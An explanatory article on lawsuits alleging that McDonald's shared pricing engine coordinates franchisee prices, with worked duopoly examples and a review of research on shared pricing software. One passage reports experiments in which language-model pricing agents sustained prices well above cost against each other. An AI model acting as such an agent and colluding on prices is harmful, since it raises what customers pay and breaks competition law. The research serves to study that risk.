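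However, those owners were resisting a discount, not a price increase, and the figure doesn't show why the other 60% to 65% complied. Some may have expected the cheap menu to bring in customers, and others may have been thinking about their next business review.

Franchisees have followed McDonald's more closely on combo meals. *Even McDonald's CEO knows the fast-food giant is too expensive* (Paoli, 2025) reported that the company and its US franchisees had agreed to price eight combos at 15% less than the same items bought separately. McDonald's supported the franchisees through a transition period, and Kempczinski told investors in August 2026 that they were still offering a discount of at least 15%. One reason for the difference, he suggested, is that owners have much less room to depart from a $5 meal deal than from the under-$3 menu, because a restaurant either charges $5 or doesn't.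 McDonald's can therefore influence prices through negotiation and support as well as through the threat of a bad review.

The portal's terms of service, which Reuters reviewed in August, also favour the company. Under the terms, franchisees are "always free to determine the final price." This fits McDonald's description of the portal as "a tool, not a mandate", and the company would struggle to claim that an owner had broken the terms by rejecting a price. But McDonald's wrote the terms, and they are weak evidence of how it treats such an owner when the franchise comes up for renewal.

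### The warning that owners "may be competitors"

McDonald's warned franchisees that they "may be competitors of each other" and must therefore understand and comply with antitrust law. It said they should consult their own lawyers if they needed more guidance.

William Kovacic, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission who directs the competition law centre at George Washington University, told Reuters that the language was "an acknowledgment there's a potential problem". He noted that the commission and other antitrust regulators had recently scrutinised pricing algorithms. McDonald's answered that it takes antitrust compliance seriously and that the guidance is not evidence of anticompetitive behaviour.

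McDonald's is right that warning people not to break the law doesn't show that anyone broke it. Companies often issue such warnings, and they would issue fewer if courts treated each one as an admission. The warning is more useful to the plaintiffs on the narrower question of whether McDonald's restaurants compete with each other at all. Daniel Francis, the antitrust scholar, says they don't in any plausible sense. Whoever drafted the portal's terms evidently thought they might, although the word "may" in them commits the company to very little. Two restaurants on the same road could compete even if most pairs of McDonald's restaurants are hundreds of miles apart.

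Under the warning, franchisees are also expected to manage a risk they can't see. An owner can easily avoid discussing prices with the owner across town. But if the engine recommends $5.89 for a Big Mac, neither the owner nor the owner's lawyer can tell from the portal whether that price is based on sales records from the restaurant across town. McDonald's and its contractors are in a much better position to know.

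### The $18 Big Mac meal

A social media post about a Big Mac meal priced at about $18 went viral in July 2023, according to RetailWire. Joe Erlinger, then president of McDonald's USA, was still responding to it in May 2024, in an open letter quoted by Restaurant Dive. He wrote that hearing about the price "frustrates and worries me", even if only one restaurant out of more than 13,700 had charged it. He said a Big Mac on its own cost $5.29 on average.

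George Michell, the Connecticut franchisee who says McDonald's own tools suggested the price, had by then been an owner for more than 30 years. He ran 37 restaurants in four states, with sales of more than $158 million in 2023. He sued McDonald's in 2024, alleging that it was using tougher franchise standards to force him to sell his restaurants cheaply and discriminating against him because he is Hispanic. He alleges that a company vice-president told him in November 2022 that unless he sold, he would lose all his restaurants as their franchise terms expired.

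Pricing is a smaller part of the suit. According to Restaurant Business' *A prominent McDonald's franchisee sues the brand*, Michell alleges that McDonald's falsely accused him of not using industry-standard advisers to set prices on the Connecticut Turnpike. He also alleges that an operations officer criticized him for "making too much money" there and ignored his costs. McDonald's calls the suit meritless and says Michell repeatedly breached his franchise agreements.

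If all of these allegations are true, the company's tools recommended a very high price while its field staff held high prices against Michell. That could happen in a large company, especially if the tools estimated what drivers on a turnpike would pay and the field staff worried about the brand. Following a recommendation would then not have protected an owner from criticism. But Reuters could not establish what the tool had recommended. When Michell first sued, Restaurant Business could not confirm that the $18 meal came from one of his restaurants, although he defended the price in a later filing. A record of the recommendations for that restaurant in 2023 would show whether he is right.

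In September 2025 Judge Nicholas Garaufis of the federal court in Brooklyn dismissed Michell's contract, fraud and retaliation claims. He allowed the discrimination claim to continue, along with a claim about other restaurants Michell ran at an airport. According to *Michell v. McDonald's Corporation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Buchalter, the judge found that the franchise agreement makes no promise of renewal and requires franchisees to follow McDonald's standards as the company revises them. Michell had also complained that McDonald's misled him by promising to decide renewals on "objective criteria", but the judge considered such assurances too general to support a fraud claim. Lathrop GPM reported that the court refused in December to let him amend his complaint or appeal the contract ruling early.

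Garaufis did not decide whether the pricing tool had suggested $18 or whether McDonald's had punished Michell over his prices. But under his reading of the agreement, a franchisee whose contract has the same wording would probably struggle to win a claim for breach of contract after rejecting the tool's recommendations and losing a renewal. The franchisee might still have another claim in states whose franchise laws limit a franchisor's right to refuse renewal.

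### The missing acceptance rate

McDonald's has not published what share of the engine's recommendations its US franchisees accept. Acceptance rates have already been an issue in the casino-hotel litigation, and the McDonald's plaintiffs will almost certainly ask for them in discovery. The deviation records that Reuters saw are the obvious place to start. Together with the prices in each restaurant's point-of-sale system, they should show what the engine recommended and what the restaurant charged before and after the recommendation.

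How often franchisees appear to follow recommendations will depend on how the parties count. Suppose the engine reviews 100 items and recommends raising the price of ten and leaving the rest alone. An owner who changes nothing has matched the recommendation for 90% of the items but rejected every increase. A useful figure would therefore cover only recommended changes and separate increases from cuts. It would also exclude company-owned restaurants, where McDonald's sets the prices.

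A high acceptance rate alone wouldn't show that McDonald's pressured owners, because they may follow advice that they find profitable. To investigate pressure, the plaintiffs would need the business reviews, notes of the phone calls and the company's decisions on renewals and new restaurants. They could compare owners whose franchises were about to expire with similar owners who had many years left. If the first group accepted far more of the recommendations, especially ones that reduced their profits, fear of losing the franchise would be a likely explanation.

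## How one engine advising competing restaurants could raise or lower prices

Even if franchisees accept every price the engine recommends, their customers might pay no more than before. This depends on whose income the engine's calculations include and whether nearby McDonald's restaurants take customers from each other. An example with invented numbers shows why.

### Two neighbouring restaurants

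Suppose two McDonald's restaurants with different owners stand a mile apart, and a burger costs either of them $3 to make. When one charges p and the other charges r, the first sells

q = 600 − 200p + 100r

burgers a day. Swapping the two prices gives the other restaurant's sales. A restaurant that raises its price by $1 therefore loses 200 sales a day. Its neighbour picks up 100 of them, and the other 100 customers go to another chain or eat at home.

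An owner who cares about only one restaurant wants to maximize (p − 3) × (600 − 200p + 100r). With r held fixed, this profit peaks where 1,200 − 400p + 100r = 0, so the best price is

p = 3 + r/4

If the neighbour charges $5.00, the restaurant earns the most by charging $4.25. The neighbour then earns the most by charging about $4.06, and the two keep adjusting until both charge $4.00. At that price, each sells 200 burgers and earns $200 a day, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price.

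If the owners choose one price p together, each restaurant sells 600 − 100p burgers and earns (p − 3) × (600 − 100p). Earnings are highest at a price of $4.50, where each restaurant sells 150 burgers and earns $225. Customers of the two restaurants buy 100 fewer burgers a day and pay 50 cents more for each of the 300 they still buy.

The joint price is higher because some customers switch to the neighbour when a restaurant raises its price. Starting from $4.00, a restaurant that adds 10 cents loses $2 a day, while its neighbour gains $10. Owners who price jointly count that $10, so they keep raising prices after an independent owner, who ignores it, would have stopped.

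A franchisee who owned both restaurants would also charge $4.50, and could do so lawfully as a single firm. Some franchisees own many restaurants (George Michell had 37), so some neighbouring McDonald's probably already have the same owner, and the engine can't reduce price competition between them.

### Why joint pricing needs discipline

Two separate owners would struggle to reach $4.50 and stay there. An owner who raises the price first, while the neighbour stays at $4.00, sees daily profit fall from $200 to $150. A shared adviser can remove that risk by recommending the increase to both at once, or by waiting until enough others have raised their prices, as the alleged 30% rule would do.

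Once both charge $4.50, each has a reason to cheat. The formula p = 3 + r/4 gives a best reply of about $4.13. An owner who cuts to that price sells 225 burgers and earns about $253, while the neighbour's profit drops to about $169.

Cheating on the joint price earns a restaurant an extra $28 a day until its neighbour notices. The neighbour can then retaliate by going back to $4.00, which costs the cheat $25 a day compared with the joint price. If the neighbour takes a week to notice, the cheat gains about $197, and eight days of retaliation cancel that gain. If it takes three months, retaliation must last more than three months to cancel the gain. Joint pricing is therefore much easier to sustain when cheating is detected quickly.

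Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020) describes how competing online poster sellers used pre-programmed pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices. Their agreement was an ordinary illegal cartel, but the algorithms made it far easier to carry out and monitor.

McDonald's franchisees can already see each other's menu prices in the app. But McDonald's also keeps detailed records of departures from its recommendations, and it can penalize an owner, while a neighbour can only retaliate. In the example, an owner gains about $10,300 a year by undercutting the joint price, but a small added risk of losing a franchise worth $2 million could outweigh that gain.

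The same records could equally be used to hold prices down, as the January 2026 value standard is meant to do. Joint pricing would last only if owners who undercut the recommendations came under pressure.

### What McDonald's earns from each sale

McDonald's franchisees in the United States pay rent and a royalty as percentages of their sales, with a minimum rent, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to investors. *The McDonald's premium?* in Restaurant Business reports that the royalty had been 4% for nearly 30 years. In January 2024, McDonald's introduced a 5% rate for new restaurants, restaurants it sells to franchisees, and some sales between franchisees. An owner who signs a new 20-year agreement for an existing restaurant keeps the old rate.

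Rent is the larger payment and varies more. According to 1851 Franchise, a trade publication, the company's 2025 disclosure document sets a base rent plus a percentage of sales, typically 8% to 15%. Franchisees told Restaurant Business that existing restaurants generally pay 11% to 13%, and new ones 15% to 19%.

The annual report implies a lower average rent. In 2025 US franchisees sold $51.9 billion of food and paid McDonald's $7.4 billion in rent, royalties and initial fees, or 14.2% of sales. Subtracting a royalty of 4% or 5% leaves about 9% or 10% for rent. The minimum rents probably matter little at most restaurants, because those due worldwide in 2026 total about $3 billion, while McDonald's collected $10.4 billion in rent in 2025.

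If both restaurants in the example charge the same price p, their combined revenue is 2p × (600 − 100p). McDonald's takes a percentage of that revenue, which is highest when the price is $3.00. At that price, the franchisees earn nothing because they only cover the cost of the burgers.

| Price at both restaurants | Each franchisee's daily profit, before fees | Combined daily sales revenue | McDonald's share at 14.2% |
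|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $0 | $1,800 | $256 |
| $4.00 (competing) | $200 | $1,600 | $227 |
| $4.50 (pricing jointly) | $225 | $1,350 | $192 |

Joint pricing would therefore cost McDonald's about $35 a day. The fees also push franchisees toward higher prices. An owner who hands over 14.2% of sales must charge about $3.50 to cover a burger that costs $3 to make. If owners treated $3.50 as their cost, competing owners would charge $4.33 instead of $4.00, and owners pricing jointly would charge $4.75 instead of $4.50.

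McDonald's behaviour over the past year or so fits these incentives. In the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, admitted that the menu had become too expensive (Fortune, 2025). US sales at established restaurants rose 2.1% that year, which the annual report attributes to customers spending more per order. In every full month from March 2026 onward, visits to US restaurants were lower than a year earlier, according to estimates by the analytics firm Placer.ai reported by NDTV. The engine's recent recommendations to cut some prices also fit, as do franchisees' objections to them, given the National Restaurant Association's estimate that restaurants' wages, rent and other expenses are up 36% since 2019.

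This makes the plaintiffs' theory harder to believe, because McDonald's would be organizing price increases that reduced its own income. The same puzzle arises in many alleged hub-and-spoke conspiracies, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner. *Analyzing Economic Incentives in Hub and Spoke Conspiracies* (2026) treats the partner's reasons for helping as a critical part of the economic analysis, and McDonald's could have several such reasons.

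McDonald's needs solvent franchisees, so it would not want them to charge $3.00. It may also gain from higher prices on food that costs little to make. If the burger in the example cost $1 to make, competition between the two restaurants would push the price down to $2.67. Sales revenue would still peak at $3.00, so McDonald's and both owners would all gain from a higher price. Soft drinks, whose ingredients are cheap, may be closer to this case than burgers are.

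McDonald's could also let franchisees earn more now and later take part of the gain through higher rent. Of the prices in the table, $4.50 produces the most combined profit for the company and the two owners, even though McDonald's share of sales is smallest at that price. Franchisees told Restaurant Business that they feared further rent increases.

McDonald's keeps the profit at the restaurants it runs itself, and there it has an owner's reasons to charge more. Suppose it ran one of the two restaurants and collected 14.2% of sales from the franchisee next door. If the franchisee kept its price at $4.00, McDonald's would do best to charge about $4.14, because some of the customers it lost would buy from the franchisee and McDonald's would receive a share of those sales. This incentive applies to few restaurants. In 2025, company-owned restaurants produced $360 million of McDonald's US restaurant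 margins, and franchised restaurants produced $6.1 billion.

### What a shared engine could change

Better estimates of demand would change prices even if the restaurants competed as hard as ever. Suppose the 600 in the formula is really 750 for a pair of restaurants at a busy junction and 450 for a pair in a quiet suburb. Owners who can't tell the difference charge $4.00 in both places. An engine that could tell the difference would recommend $4.50 at the junction and $3.50 in the suburb, and each price would still be the owner's best reply to a competing neighbour. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, study an adviser with this kind of advantage, one that can adjust prices to changing demand better than its clients can.

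The four restaurants sell the same number of burgers in total, but the junction has more customers, and they lose more than the suburban customers gain. The restaurants are still competing, though, and antitrust law generally allows a business to work out what its customers will pay.

Using one restaurant's nonpublic data to advise another can be just as innocent, because pooled records improve the estimates. But the two restaurants' records also show how many customers who left one went to the other. Anyone setting the two prices jointly needs that number, but an independent owner doesn't, because the owner's best price depends on how many customers leave, regardless of where they go. Ezrachi and Stucke (2024) describe a similar arrangement in student housing, where a software provider collects sensitive nonpublic information from each landlord and calculates the most profitable rents. For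 McDonald's, the harm would depend on whether the engine uses the data only to improve its estimates or also to set prices jointly.

Prices rise at customers' expense if the engine's objective counts the neighbouring restaurant's profit. If the engine gives the neighbour's profit the same weight as the restaurant's own, it will recommend $4.50 to both. At half the weight, it will recommend $4.20. This can happen without anyone telling the engine to collude. A developer might ask it to maximize the total profit of every McDonald's in a town, thinking of that as an ordinary business target, and would get the same result. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), which studies batteries that sell power into electricity markets, argues that a common provider can turn shared information into correlated behaviour wherever competitors delegate frequent decisions to it.

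No public evidence shows that the McDonald's engine factors in neighbouring restaurants' profits when it recommends prices. It might be designed to maximise each restaurant's own profit, the chain's sales or some mixture, subject to rules from headquarters. Internal documents could settle this more directly than any analysis of menu prices.

Economists have mostly studied outside advisers that charge competing firms for their software. The economist Joseph Harrington argues in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that such an adviser may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its clients' support or even their knowledge. He also says that, unlike ordinary price-fixing agreements, these algorithms can improve efficiency by fitting prices more closely to market conditions.

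In *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*, Harrington (2025) compares firms that independently decide to adopt an algorithm with firms that agree to adopt it together. In his model, an agreement leads the developer to design the algorithm to maximize the firms' joint profit, much as a cartel manager would. According to Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, this might show up in data as the algorithm's prices rising as more firms adopt it, and adopters charging more on average than other firms.

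In the two-restaurant example, an engine that advises one restaurant and maximizes only that restaurant's profit would not recommend more than $4.00 while the neighbour charges $4.00. If it advises both and maximizes their combined profit, it can recommend $4.50 to each.

This test would be hard to run on McDonald's because the engine makes recommendations for nearly the whole US chain, leaving few restaurants for comparison. Owners who ignore the recommendations could stand in for non-adopters, but they may differ in other ways, such as having unusually high costs. McDonald's also earns its money from food sales, so its interests differ from a software company's.

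### How price fixing could produce different prices

Price differences between McDonald's restaurants do not rule out coordination. Michael Thomas found different prices at the restaurants near his home, and Reuters found a $1.20 gap between two in Fresno.

In the earlier example of the junction and the suburb, competing restaurants that know their local demand charge $4.50 at the junction and $3.50 in the suburb. If each pair priced jointly, the junction pair would charge $5.25 and the suburban pair $3.75. They would overcharge by 75 cents at the junction and 25 cents in the suburb, and the price gap between the two places would grow from $1.00 to $1.50.

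Three franchisees said that the engine had widened existing price gaps. Coordination could do that, but so could better estimates, which in the example create a $1.00 gap between places where owners had charged the same price. The level of a price is also weak evidence of coordination by itself, since $4.50 is both the competitive price at the junction and the joint price for the original pair.

Accurate local pricing can make collusion more tempting. *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm* finds that the better an adviser's algorithm is at responding to demand, the more firms gain by colluding through it. In the example, if nobody could tell the junction from the suburb, joint pricing would raise a restaurant's average daily profit from $200 to $225. With an engine that can tell them apart, joint pricing would raise it from $250 to about $281, a gain of $31 instead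 of $25. So the engine's accuracy, which is McDonald's best argument that it serves a legitimate purpose, doesn't make collusion less likely.

### If McDonald's restaurants compete only with other chains

The example depends on 100 customers switching from one McDonald's to the other when a price rises by $1. Antitrust scholar Daniel Francis told Reuters, in an article that Claims Journal republished, that he thinks there is no meaningful competition of this kind.

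If he is right, those 100 customers go to a rival such as Burger King. Suppose Burger King charges $4.00 and doesn't react. Each McDonald's then sells 1,000 − 200p burgers, whatever the other McDonald's charges. Its best price is still $4.00, which still earns it $200, but $4.00 is now also the best joint price. If both owners charged $4.50, each would sell only 100 burgers and earn $150. An engine that maximized the two restaurants' combined profit would recommend the same prices as one that maximized each restaurant's profit separately, and pooling their data could improve its estimates without weakening any competition between them.

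Francis's argument can hold even if some customers switch to the other McDonald's. Suppose that 20 of the 100 customers go there and 80 go to Burger King, which still charges $4.00. Competing owners would again charge $4.00, and the best joint price would be about $4.06. At that price, each restaurant would earn an extra 56 cents a day, too little to justify organizing a conspiracy.

But the assumption that Burger King doesn't react helps his side. If Burger King raised its prices when McDonald's charged more for burgers, McDonald's would lose fewer customers, and joint pricing would be more profitable.

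The company's annual report gives Francis some support. Its section on competition lists other restaurants, convenience stores, cafés and street stalls, and doesn't mention competition between McDonald's restaurants. But that section is for investors and covers threats to the chain as a whole, which doesn't lose a customer who moves from one McDonald's to another. The portal's warning that franchisees "may be competitors" is more relevant because it was written for the owners themselves.

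Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee, one of the two scholars who described the student housing arrangement, is more pessimistic about pricing software. He told Reuters to expect more collusion as more companies let algorithms set their prices. He was talking about the technology in general, though, and both sides could cite his work with Ezrachi. They note that, in economic theory, collusion typically occurs where there are few sellers and their goods are interchangeable. Big Macs from two McDonald's are nearly identical, which helps the plaintiffs, but most towns have plenty of other places to buy a burger, which helps the defense.

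The answer probably varies by location. Two McDonald's at the same motorway exit, with no other restaurant for miles, could resemble the original example, while two in a city centre full of fast food could resemble Francis's version. The sales records central to the lawsuits could show which description fits where, because they record what happened at one McDonald's each time another nearby changed its prices.

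## What studies have found about shared pricing software and nearby burger restaurants

No published study appears to have measured the McDonald's pricing engine or its effect on menu prices. Economists have studied the two parts of the plaintiffs' theory separately, asking whether neighbouring restaurants of one chain compete on price and whether prices rise when competitors use pricing software. Most of the burger research is about 20 years old, and the software research covers apartments, petrol stations, electricity and simulated markets.

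### Competition between restaurants of the same chain

In *Product Positioning and Competition* (2005), Thomadsen used menu prices he had collected in the summer of 1999 from all 64 McDonald's and 39 Burger King restaurants in Santa Clara County, California. A Big Mac meal cost between $2.99 and $4.09, and averaged $3.46. He had no sales figures. He assumed that each franchisee chose the most profitable prices given what nearby restaurants charged, and estimated which costs and customer preferences would best explain the prices he saw.

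He estimated that customers would travel only about a third of a mile to save $1. At that rate, a second McDonald's a mile away would have to charge $3.24 less to attract a typical customer standing outside the first, which would make the meal almost free. Customers who live or work between the two would switch for a much smaller discount, so competition depends on how many of them there are. In his simulations of one McDonald's and one Burger King, prices were lowest when the restaurants were close together and rose by more than 10% before levelling off at a distance of about two miles.

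Thomadsen simulated mergers in a companion paper, *The Effect of Ownership Structure on Prices in Geographically Differentiated Industries* (2005). An owner who acquires a second restaurant prices the two jointly, so a simulated merger also predicts what two separate owners would charge if they coordinated fully. He found that mergers could raise prices a lot, that the effect shrank as the distance between the restaurants grew, and that mergers among market leaders generally raised prices more than mergers among weaker firms.

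Mergers could raise prices even when the restaurants were so far apart that neither had affected the other's prices. A distant competitor gives customers another option, which pushes prices down. It also takes the customers who live farthest away and are least willing to pay, which makes it profitable to charge the rest more. At about two miles, the two effects roughly cancel out. Two McDonald's restaurants could therefore be competitors even if the opening of one had not changed prices at the other.

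Thomadsen's model can't show whether Daniel Francis is right that McDonald's restaurants don't compete with each other, because it assumes that franchisees do. *Hamburger Prices and Spatial Econometrics* (Kalnins, 2003) tried to test this with hamburger prices from Texas. Nearby restaurants of the same chain with different owners tended to have similar prices, while the prices of neighbouring restaurants from different chains were unrelated. Kalnins concluded that customers see a chain's nearby locations as substitutes but don't see different chains' burgers as close substitutes, which is nearly the reverse of Francis's view.

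In *What Drives the Price of a Big Mac?*, a much larger study, Alfaro, Loveridge and colleagues examined 10,585 Big Mac prices from 2023. They also found that prices at nearby McDonald's restaurants were correlated, but they drew the opposite conclusion and interpreted this as a sign of limited competition within the brand. They found that McDonald's restaurants charged significantly less when rival chains were nearby.

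The correlation could reflect competition, because competing owners raise their prices when a neighbour does. But high local wages would also raise prices at both restaurants, and by 2023 the pricing engine might too. Kalnins offers some evidence against the wage explanation, because a Burger King across the road from a McDonald's faces much the same local wages, yet their prices didn't match.

The lack of correlation between chains is also weak evidence that they don't compete. In Thomadsen's simulations, a 1% price change at one chain's restaurant moved the other's price by less than 0.1%, even though a nearby rival lowered prices, mostly by giving customers somewhere else to eat. Alfaro and colleagues' finding about rival chains is more useful because it concerns how high prices are, and it supports Francis. Still, chains choose where to open, and they may cluster where customers are unusually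 sensitive to price.

Many neighbouring McDonald's restaurants may have the same owner. Kalnins and Lafontaine (2004), in *Multi-unit Ownership in Franchising*, looked at every restaurant that seven large fast-food chains opened in Texas between 1980 and 1995. Franchisees who already had restaurants nearby were much more likely to get the new one. If McDonald's assigns its restaurants in the same way, its franchisees compete with each other mostly at the edges of their territories.

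Customers can now compare restaurants' prices in an app before they set off. Thomadsen assumed in his model that they could already do this in 1999. Delivery also lets customers order from a restaurant farther away without making the trip. Both changes could make neighbouring McDonald's restaurants compete harder than they did in his data. Loyalty discounts make the effect harder to measure from menu prices.

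### Why franchisees charge more than McDonald's does

Santa Clara County also provides some of the best evidence on how company-owned and franchised restaurants price differently. In 1999, 18 of the 21 company-owned McDonald's restaurants there charged $2.99 for a Big Mac meal, the lowest price in the county, compared with only two of the 43 franchised ones. Francine Lafontaine studied the same question in *Pricing Decisions in Franchised Chains* (1995), using fast-food chains in the Pittsburgh and Detroit areas. Most later work also finds that company-owned restaurants charge less.

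*Price Advertising In Franchised Chains* (Ater and Rigbi, 2007) compares McDonald's prices in Santa Clara County in 1999 and 2006. In 2002, McDonald's had launched its Dollar Menu, advertising a handful of items nationally at $1 each, though franchisees could decline to offer it. Franchisees charged 12.4% more than company-owned restaurants for a Big Mac meal in 1999 and 3.6% more in 2006. For the double cheeseburger, which was on the Dollar Menu, the gap fell from 9% to zero.

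The Big Mac meal wasn't on the Dollar Menu, but customers could easily buy a $1 burger instead, so franchisees had less room to charge extra for the meal. The gap for the Filet-O-Fish meal, which had no close substitute on the Dollar Menu, hardly changed. McDonald's had apparently lowered franchisees' prices through advertising, without setting them. The evidence covers only one county on two dates seven years apart, and the sales data on which items were substitutes came from one restaurant.

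Ater and Rigbi argue that franchisees charge more than is best for the chain because they bear only part of the damage to its reputation. A customer who overpays at one McDonald's may avoid all of them for a while. Consistent with this argument, franchisees charged a larger premium near highways, where fewer customers return to the same restaurant.

The earlier two-restaurant example left this effect out. A price increase at one restaurant can send customers to its neighbour, but the neighbour also loses customers if the increase puts people off McDonald's altogether. An engine that counted this effect might recommend lower prices than competing franchisees would choose. Even with proof that the engine maximizes the combined profits of several restaurants, showing that customers paid more would therefore also require evidence of how they behave.

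### Software that learns to avoid competing

Pricing software could weaken competition in two different ways. Each firm might run its own program, and the programs might learn from experience not to undercut one another because it is unprofitable. Or competitors might take their prices from a common adviser that has pooled their data. The McDonald's plaintiffs allege the second, but much of the research is about the first.

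The best-known study of real prices, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its prices, and how it reacted to competitors, crude oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations.

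Stations that expected to benefit might have been the first to buy the software, which would make it look more effective than it was. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for encouragement from headquarters. In a separate article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) estimated that the software raised margins by about 15%. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. These figures replace the lower ones, 9% and 28%, in a 2020 draft by Assad.

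These increases are in margins, not pump prices. For example, if a station's margin is 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 15% higher margin adds 1.5 cents, or 1%, to the price.

After every station in a market had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Instant matching discourages price cuts because the station that cuts first gains almost no customers. But the researchers couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same software. The results could reflect separate programs that learned to match each other, a common adviser, or some of both.

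Laboratory experiments are clearer about the mechanism because researchers choose the software. Recent experiments have tested language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most of the older learning programs they tested ended up charging close to cost, but two copies of a language model could keep prices well above cost when each saw its rival's past prices and chose a new price every round.

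When the researchers instead gave the models a summary of past results and let them revise their pricing only every 25 rounds, prices moved toward the competitive level, so the same technology produced high or low prices depending on its setup. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) had language models design complete pricing rules in the same setting as human participants. The more advanced models reached higher prices than most of the human groups, while an older Llama model did worse than the humans' baseline group.

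These results may not hold in markets with more firms or more varied pricing agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that nearly all such studies involve only two firms, although high prices are harder to sustain with more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that differences between the agents also make high prices harder to sustain, because a less patient agent has more reason to undercut the others for a quick profit. Such differences wouldn't protect McDonald's customers in the same way, since every franchisee gets advice from the same engine.

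There is little reason to think that the McDonald's engine learned to avoid competition by itself. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, older programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle at competitive prices. McDonald's sends out guidance at least three times a year. At three rounds a year, 100,000 rounds would take more than 33,000 years. Language models adapt much faster, but public accounts describe an engine that uses demand estimates and rules from headquarters, not agents experimenting against each other.

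### Competitors who share an adviser

The closest evidence to the McDonald's allegations comes from apartment rentals. RealPage, a property software company, uses data from landlords to recommend rents, and managers reportedly accept its recommendations 80% to 90% of the time. For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected rents and occupancy for US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. They used press releases, industry surveys and social media profiles to work out which management companies used pricing software.

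Researchers found that during the recession of 2008 to 2010, apartment buildings that used the software charged lower rents than similar buildings and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The software seems to have helped managers react to the market, as McDonald's says its engine does.

But the researchers also found that users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software. A competing program's local share had no statistically significant effect. This pattern could mean that users of the same program were in effect pricing together, or that costs had risen where the software was popular.

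Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether landlords who use the same pricing software set rents independently or jointly. They first estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. From those estimates they calculated the markup each building would charge if it maximized its own profit, and the markup it would charge if all users of the same software maximized their combined profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs. The estimate based on the right explanation shouldn't vary with things that affect only competition. By this test, joint pricing explained the rents better than independent pricing among users of the same software, but the researchers found no significant sign of coordination between users of different programs.

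They estimate that the extra markup averaged $25 per apartment per month in 2019. That comes to about $1.26 billion a year across the 4.2 million apartments they say use such software, less than their own total of $1.5 billion. They didn't have access to the algorithms and don't say that anyone broke the law. They use "coordination" to mean only that the prices fit joint profit maximization better. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to separate the effects of collusion from those of better information.

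The White House Council of Economic Advisers reached a higher figure, an average of $70 a month, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing group NLIHC. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the council says it tried to isolate the effect of coordination and didn't estimate the software's overall effect on rents. The council took its estimates of renters' price sensitivity from an earlier version of the apartment study, so its figure doesn't independently confirm that study.

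Those estimates show how much a recommended price depends on whether the software considers demand for one seller or for all of them. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 4.79% of its demand, according to the methods appendix of CEA (2024). If every building does so, total demand falls by only 1.93%, because renters can't avoid the increase by moving to a competitor. In the earlier formula for a burger that costs $3 to make, an elasticity of 4.79 gives a price of $3.79, and one of 1.93 gives $6.23. Calder-Wang and Kim couldn't tell which kind of elasticity RealPage used, and it is also unclear which kind the McDonald's engine uses.

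A second example of software shared by competitors comes from Australia, where battery owners use it to decide when to sell stored power and at what price. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, by Nicolas Eschenbaum, tests whether batteries with the same software behave like competitors. Eschenbaum recalculated what would have happened if a battery had offered more of its power at a low price. In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of other owners' batteries running on the same software. His results suggest that the software gave those profits almost the same weight as the battery's own. He then replaced the other batteries with 500 comparable groups that used different software, and none explained the behaviour as well.

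The effect appeared only where one software provider handled more than about 30% of the battery capacity competing to set the price. This threshold is unrelated to the 30% rule that Thomas alleges. Above about 70%, a single owner usually dominated, so there were too few separate owners to test. Eschenbaum estimated the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year. Bids can change every five minutes, so owners probably rarely override the software, whereas a franchisee has months to consider a new burger price.

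Shared pricing software could also weaken competition by leading restaurants to make the same pricing mistakes. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) describes how firms with similar data or models can end up with correlated prices and less uncertainty about what their rivals will do. For instance, if the McDonald's engine overestimated demand across a town, every restaurant that followed it would charge too much at the same time, and none would lose customers to a neighbouring McDonald's that had judged the market better.

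### Harrington's test for an agreement

Harrington's test looks for prices that rise as more firms adopt the same software. The test depends on what the software's developer is trying to maximize. If the firms have agreed to adopt the software, the developer tries to maximize their joint profit. If each firm decides for itself, the developer tries to maximize what a firm will pay for the software, which is the difference between the firm's profit with it and without it.

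In Harrington's model, a developer selling pricing software to independent firms keeps the average price at the competitive level and makes money by matching prices more closely to demand. If the software raised prices for every firm using it, a firm without it could undercut them and take their customers, which would make the software less attractive to buy.

The difference is easy to see with the demand figures from the two-restaurant example. Suppose that many restaurants face that demand, and that each one gains or loses customers according to the average price at the others. Harrington's formulas then give these average prices:

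| Restaurants using the software | Users' price if they agreed to adopt it | Price at other restaurants | Everyone's price if each decided independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.07 | $4.01 | $4.00 |
| 50% | $4.17 | $4.02 | $4.00 |
| 75% | $4.31 | $4.06 | $4.00 |
| 100% | $4.50 | – | $4.00 |

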